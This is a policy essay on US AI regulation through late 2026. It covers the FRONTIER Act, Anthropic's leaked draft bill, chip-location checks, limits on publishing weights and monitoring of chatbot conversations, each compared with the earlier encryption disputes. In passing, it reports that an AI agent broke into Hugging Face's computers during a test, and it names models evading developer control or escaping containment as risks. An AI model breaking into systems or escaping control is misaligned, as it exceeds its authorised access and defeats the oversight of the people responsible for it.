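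On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from the larger draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also replace state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

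Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as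 the payment did not depend on the result.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act sets requirements for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

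To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He was "viscerally angry" about the bill, which would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they already are.

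Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment. His objection that the draft is too rigid is harder to answer. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could not fill the gap, so every improvement would need another act of Congress.

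Anthropic first defended the proposals. A spokesperson told *Politico*, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that the text translated Anthropic's published ideas for a few interested offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a bill a company circulates is normally what it is asking for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

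In his December post replying to Bullock, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as if it were a complete bill, and making the clause on state laws too broad. He said he had not read the draft himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on it.

Amodei now supports mandatory tests and audits in addition to companies' internal risk assessments, with evaluators given access similar to an employee's, according to the translation of his post in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He also supports waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and would let regulators delay or block a release on safety grounds. He wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states may exceed. These positions are much closer to what the advocates want, but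 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan many bills on AI and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). If the outgoing Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act by 3 January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

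The new majority removes one obstacle to regulation, but the president has dismissed calls for it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans, to enact it. Obernolte's role in the FRONTIER Act suggests that some Republicans would accept a federal standard, most likely in return for overriding state laws.

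Public opinion favors the advocates. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But "guardrails" could mean anything from SB 53 to the pause on advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Public opinion can also be slow to change policy, as when hostility to the Clipper Chip did not quickly end key escrow.

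In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. If so, advocates will have to try to pass a federal bill while blocking any version that would lose them more in state law than they gain in federal law.

### Whether the rules favour incumbents

Critics of AI safety laws often say that large companies support these laws to keep smaller rivals out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's December post, other critics said he wanted to suppress freely downloadable models, which compete with Anthropic's products.

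The economic argument is generally sound, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 1 percent for one that earns $500 million, and 25 percent for a start-up that earns $20 million. The state laws address this by reserving their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up would pay none of this cost.

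Exemptions do not resolve the concerns of companies that publish their models for anyone to download. These companies cannot recall a model after release, so a rule that lets regulators block or withdraw one could affect them more than it affects Anthropic, which runs its models on computers it controls. SB 1047 partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

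The companies' behaviour is also evidence against the claim that strict rules help incumbents in general, since OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. The narrower charge that such rules help Anthropic in particular is harder to dismiss. The company already lets outside evaluators work inside it, so it could comply with a rule requiring frequent evaluations more easily than its rivals could. But the most criticised clauses of its leaked draft would have protected developers from the government, which suggests a different motive. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

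Researchers writing for LawAI propose another way to keep compliance costs from shielding large firms. A law would take effect only once an AI system could check compliance cheaply and accurately. In their example, a law on exports of risky models, a check could cost no more than $10,000 per model, error rates could not exceed 1 percent, and every covered company would have to be able to buy the system on fair terms. They acknowledge that a hostile administration could refuse to certify that such a system existed. Automation also cannot reduce the burden of waiting periods, such as those Amodei supports.

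### Common ground between two camps

In August 2024, a month before Newsom's veto, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that advocates of AI regulation were losing to industry partly because they were fighting each other. Toner had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Arnold and Toner called one camp "doomers", who fear future catastrophes, and the other "ethicists", who worry about present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. Many ethicists thought talk of extinction distracted from these harms, and many doomers thought the harms trivial by comparison.

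Arnold and Toner listed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

- more technical expertise in government
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits, perhaps overseen by a body like the one that supervises American accounting firms
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management
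- clear legal liability for harm

Newsom's veto message partly supports their diagnosis. He objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, which is close to the ethicists' complaint. Companies had also criticised the bill for regulating models rather than their uses, so a united front might have removed only one of his arguments.

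Since then, governments have adopted parts of the list. California and New York require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois requires audits. None of the three laws specifies who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Their main requirements concern catastrophes, so a company can comply with California's SB 53 without saying anything about biased hiring software. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The doomers had won the kind of policy that Arnold and Toner recommended, but it mainly addressed their own concerns.

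The two camps have cooperated best against a common threat. The Senate's 99–1 vote depended on people who cared about songwriters, children and state powers as well as those who feared catastrophe. The later federal proposals make such an alliance harder to repeat. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI but explicitly spare those on child safety, which gives child-safety groups less reason to oppose the proposals.

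### Transparency duties and the encryption safeguards

Legislators in Australia and Canada gave their governments a power over encryption and, as a concession to experts, added wording that limited it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do almost the opposite. They impose new duties on companies, as experts wanted, but give the government little power to act on what it learns. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the state does not set the standard that the framework must meet, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

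Publishing a developer's framework is still useful because anyone can compare it with what the company does, whereas cryptographers cannot examine a secret British notice. Incident reports are less open, because California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

Disclosure can also lead to stronger rules. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Illinois enacted the audits that California had dropped. States can do this as long as federal law does not preempt them, so a federal bill's clause on state laws may matter more to safety advocates than any single duty in the bill.

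The thresholds in Anthropic's draft work more like the term "systemic weakness" in Australian law, because a few undefined words determine how much they allow. An agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, has not necessarily put 50 lives or $1 billion at risk. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that something far worse was foreseeable and imminent.

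## Where the encryption precedent counts against AI safety proposals

Opponents of AI safety laws can also quote the cryptographers. Some safety advocates want location verification on exported AI chips, some want to restrict the publication of powerful models, and some want companies to monitor what people ask their systems. Cryptographers have opposed similar measures: government mechanisms inside private products, export controls on software, and the scanning of private messages. An AI proposal can have some of the faults they found but not others.

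### Location checks on AI chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get them there. In May 2025 eight House members from both parties proposed the Chip Security Act, which would have chipmakers verify the location of their products, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate version gave exporters 180 days to comply (PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*). The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the bill.

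The proposal's House sponsor later softened it. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way to tell whether exported data-centre chips have been diverted. That could be an inspection, a signed statement from an American company that controls the chips, or an electronic location check.

In an electronic check, a trusted server, for example in Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, but he could cheat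 by extracting the chip's key and answering from a computer in Singapore.

Supporters attached the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. In August the White House and the technology industry opposed all three (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). A scandal over a reported affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy then revived the bills, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave negotiators the last approval they needed, and they expected to publish the combined text within days (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it.

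### Nvidia and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia designs most of the chips concerned. In an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" that would destroy trust in American technology. One section described the Clipper Chip as a central weakness that adversaries could exploit.

The company wrote, incorrectly, that researchers had found flaws that let malicious parties tamper with Clipper's software. The flaw Matt Blaze found was in a hardware chip, and it let users evade the government's access without letting strangers in. The nearest equivalent here is a flaw that lets a smuggler fake a location, which would make the check useless but would not endanger honest customers.

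Nvidia also had a commercial motive. The American government had just let it sell China the H20, one of its less advanced chips, after what CPO Magazine calls intense personal lobbying by Huang. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia's executives over suspected tracking features. The company published its statement the following week, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

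In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. On 30 November the company announced that foreign firms that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. This makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is impossible, though it can still object to a legal mandate.

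Researchers who favour controls in chips had answered the security objection before Nvidia raised it. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued in a January 2024 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund mostly attacks Nvidia's motives, pointing out that Huang had claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smuggling happens. His admission answers the question about smuggling, but not the question of whether the tracking software would be secure.

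### Which premises carry over to chips

A location check exposes no message content, so it avoids the worst consequence that cryptographers feared from key escrow. The rest of their argument applies much more to a remote off switch than to a location check.

| Premise about access to messages | Location check | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity brings flaws | Applies to electronic checks, which need new software; does not apply to inspections | Applies, and a flaw could stop the chip |
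| Stored keys become a target | Partly: thieves could learn who holds which chips, and where | Applies fully: one stolen key might stop many data centres |
| Forward secrecy is lost | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Unacceptable governments get in | Partly: other governments may demand the location data | Applies: other governments may demand the switch |
| Criminals switch | Weaker, because few companies make comparable chips | Weaker, for the same reason |

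The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the first objection. The objection has less force against Huizenga's text than against the original bill, because inspections would now satisfy the law and Commerce would have to study whether any stronger measures would add vulnerabilities.

Evasion also works differently, because a criminal who used an unescrowed phone left the police without a key, while a chip that stops responding at least shows Commerce which buyer to inspect. Huizenga's text lets the department require reports of failed checks. But Chinese companies can rent chips that sit legally in data centres abroad, which a location check would not flag. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, addresses such rentals.

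The Chinese summons showed that foreign buyers' distrust is real, but American export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China. The bill would harm American sales more if buyers in Europe, the Gulf or South-East Asia switched to Chinese chips. As with escrow in the 1990s, hardly anyone has tested whether they would. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department waive the rules if they unduly burden American competitiveness.

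The cryptographers' case against remote shutdown is much stronger, because a thief could do enormous damage without reading anything. Huizenga's text states that it does not "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid one, and Commerce could later impose "enhanced" mechanisms after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use. Canada's privacy commissioner found the same kind of gap in Bill C-22. Foster plans a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If that system failed, or an attacker took it over, honest customers could lose the use of their chips.

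### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Developers who publish weights cannot prevent users from removing the safeguards. Some safety advocates therefore want limits on publishing the most dangerous models, and their opponents cite the failure of American export controls on encryption software.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and calls encryption a "cautionary tale". Controls on strong encryption probably slowed its spread, but motivated users, who may have worried the security agencies most, got it anyway. The controls also did lasting damage by forcing standards to include weak "export-grade" options, and in 2023 researchers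 found related flaws in a radio standard that emergency services use.

Vermeer thinks control had some chance of working at first. In the late 1970s, after a public quarrel over whether a cryptography symposium would break the export rules, the NSA began talking to universities. They agreed that the agency had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research and that the reviews should be limited. The arrangement weakened as commercial demand grew and companies felt excluded from decisions. Vermeer concludes that controls need the continuing agreement of the people they bind, and warns against relying heavily on control of software or model weights.

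The same study gives some support to chip controls. Vermeer thinks nuclear governance is the better model if dangerous AI remains expensive and depends on equipment that governments can track. Encryption is the relevant warning if people can build dangerous models cheaply on ordinary computers.

Cost is the main difference today between encryption software and advanced AI. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, while California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few companies can spend that much, and a government can find all of them before they publish anything. After publication this difference mostly disappears, because model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was. A model that costs $100 million to train this year will probably cost much less to match in a few years.

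The purpose of a limit also matters. Encryption protects the people who use it, so the export controls left ordinary customers less safe. Withholding a model that is very good at hacking could make other people safer, and even a delay of several months would give software makers time to repair their systems. That was Anthropic's reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. By this standard, the slower spread that Vermeer describes would be a partial success. But defenders also use published models, so a limit would hinder them somewhat.

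Foreign supply is the harder problem. In the 1990s American companies could point to foreign encryption products that their customers would buy instead. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported a similar problem with downloadable Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. The chairs called this a security risk. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

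The chairs' recommendations restrict who may use a model, not who may publish one, so they avoid part of the problem that defeated the export controls. But they do nothing about a criminal who downloads the same weights. If the United States limited only its own publishers, it could push more users towards the Chinese models that worry the chairs. A limit on publication would probably need China's agreement, whereas nobody needed China's agreement to sell encryption software at home.

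American publishers of model weights could also go to court. The encryption cases of the 1990s never finally settled how far free speech protects source code, and weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, since nobody can read them for their ideas.

### Reading conversations with AI systems

Unlike an encrypted messaging service, a chatbot service has to process a user's words on its own computers to reply. It can usually meet a duty to monitor these conversations without a new key or a scanner on the user's phone, so the cryptographers' objections to exceptional access mostly do not apply.

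AI companies already look for misuse. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025, it had banned a Canadian user over conversations about violence but had not told the police. That user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. A legal duty to report might have led the police to the user, though one case is not enough to estimate how many harmless people the police would also have visited.

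The arithmetic of false alarms from the encryption disputes does apply to AI monitoring. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and 100 come from people planning serious violence. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest produces about 100,000 false alarms. If a slower, more careful model then clears 99 percent of the innocent conversations and keeps 90 percent of the dangerous ones, human reviewers receive about 1,000 innocent conversations and 81 dangerous ones, which they could read in a day. But this assumes the two models make independent mistakes, and both may well flag a novelist writing about a murder.

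The worry that surveillance will widen applies almost unchanged to monitoring chatbots. A system that scans conversations for planned killings can also scan them for planned protests, and people tell chatbots things about their health and marriages that they might not tell a friend. Careful offenders could avoid monitoring by running a downloaded model on their own computers, though careless ones probably would not, as Stewart Baker argued about telephones.

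Some companies now process AI requests in a way that prevents even the companies themselves from reading them. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Meta announced one for WhatsApp in 2025. A general duty to monitor would force these companies to abandon that protection or check requests on the user's phone, the same choice that the European Commission's 2022 draft gave encrypted messengers. The cryptographers' objections to scanning apply in full here. Exempting such systems would avoid the conflict but would also show offenders which services to use.

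Advocates worried mainly about loss of control could ask for monitoring only of companies' own tests, which exposes no customer's conversation. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in such a test.

### Whether states can lock AI down

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that the encryption disputes are a poor guide to AI because no government could control encryption, whereas AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A government could also use the most advanced AI to monitor everyone else's chips and models, so its control might last. He expects the American security agencies to take more control of frontier AI after each new scare.

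As recent evidence, he says the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, asked OpenAI to delay a release, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market until the company satisfied it about the safeguards. It did most of this by informal pressure. Such pressure had also worked in the encryption dispute, when the FBI's director persuaded AT&T to use the Clipper Chip, but dozens of other companies could still sell encryption. Today the government can reach most of the American companies building frontier AI with a few telephone calls.

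The contrast with encryption is less sharp than Leicht makes it. Britain got Apple to withdraw its strongest iCloud protection, while PGP spread despite a criminal investigation of its author. Governments can control a company that runs a service far more easily than software that anyone can copy. That makes Claude and ChatGPT easier to control than published model weights. Leicht expects officials to press cloud companies not to host open models and to tighten government purchasing rules. Those measures would keep open models out of many businesses, but people could still run them on private servers and in China.

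Companies still have some power over the government. Nvidia won permission to sell the H20 in 2025. Faisal reports that later that year the company, with White House support, got an earlier chip bill removed from the defence package. In 2026 Nvidia seems to be losing, after a scandal that safety advocates did not plan. This fits well with Leicht's prediction that shocks drive new controls. The prediction that the controls will last is untested, since the waiver in Huizenga's text would let a later administration relax the location rules.

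Leicht does not welcome the lockdown he predicts. Much as cryptographers asked which governments would hold the keys, he asks which officials would decide who may use the best AI, and whether outsiders could check their classified reasons. He wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and independent evaluators to become good enough that intelligence agencies cannot claim to be the only competent judges. He concedes that none of this would stop a government determined to take control.
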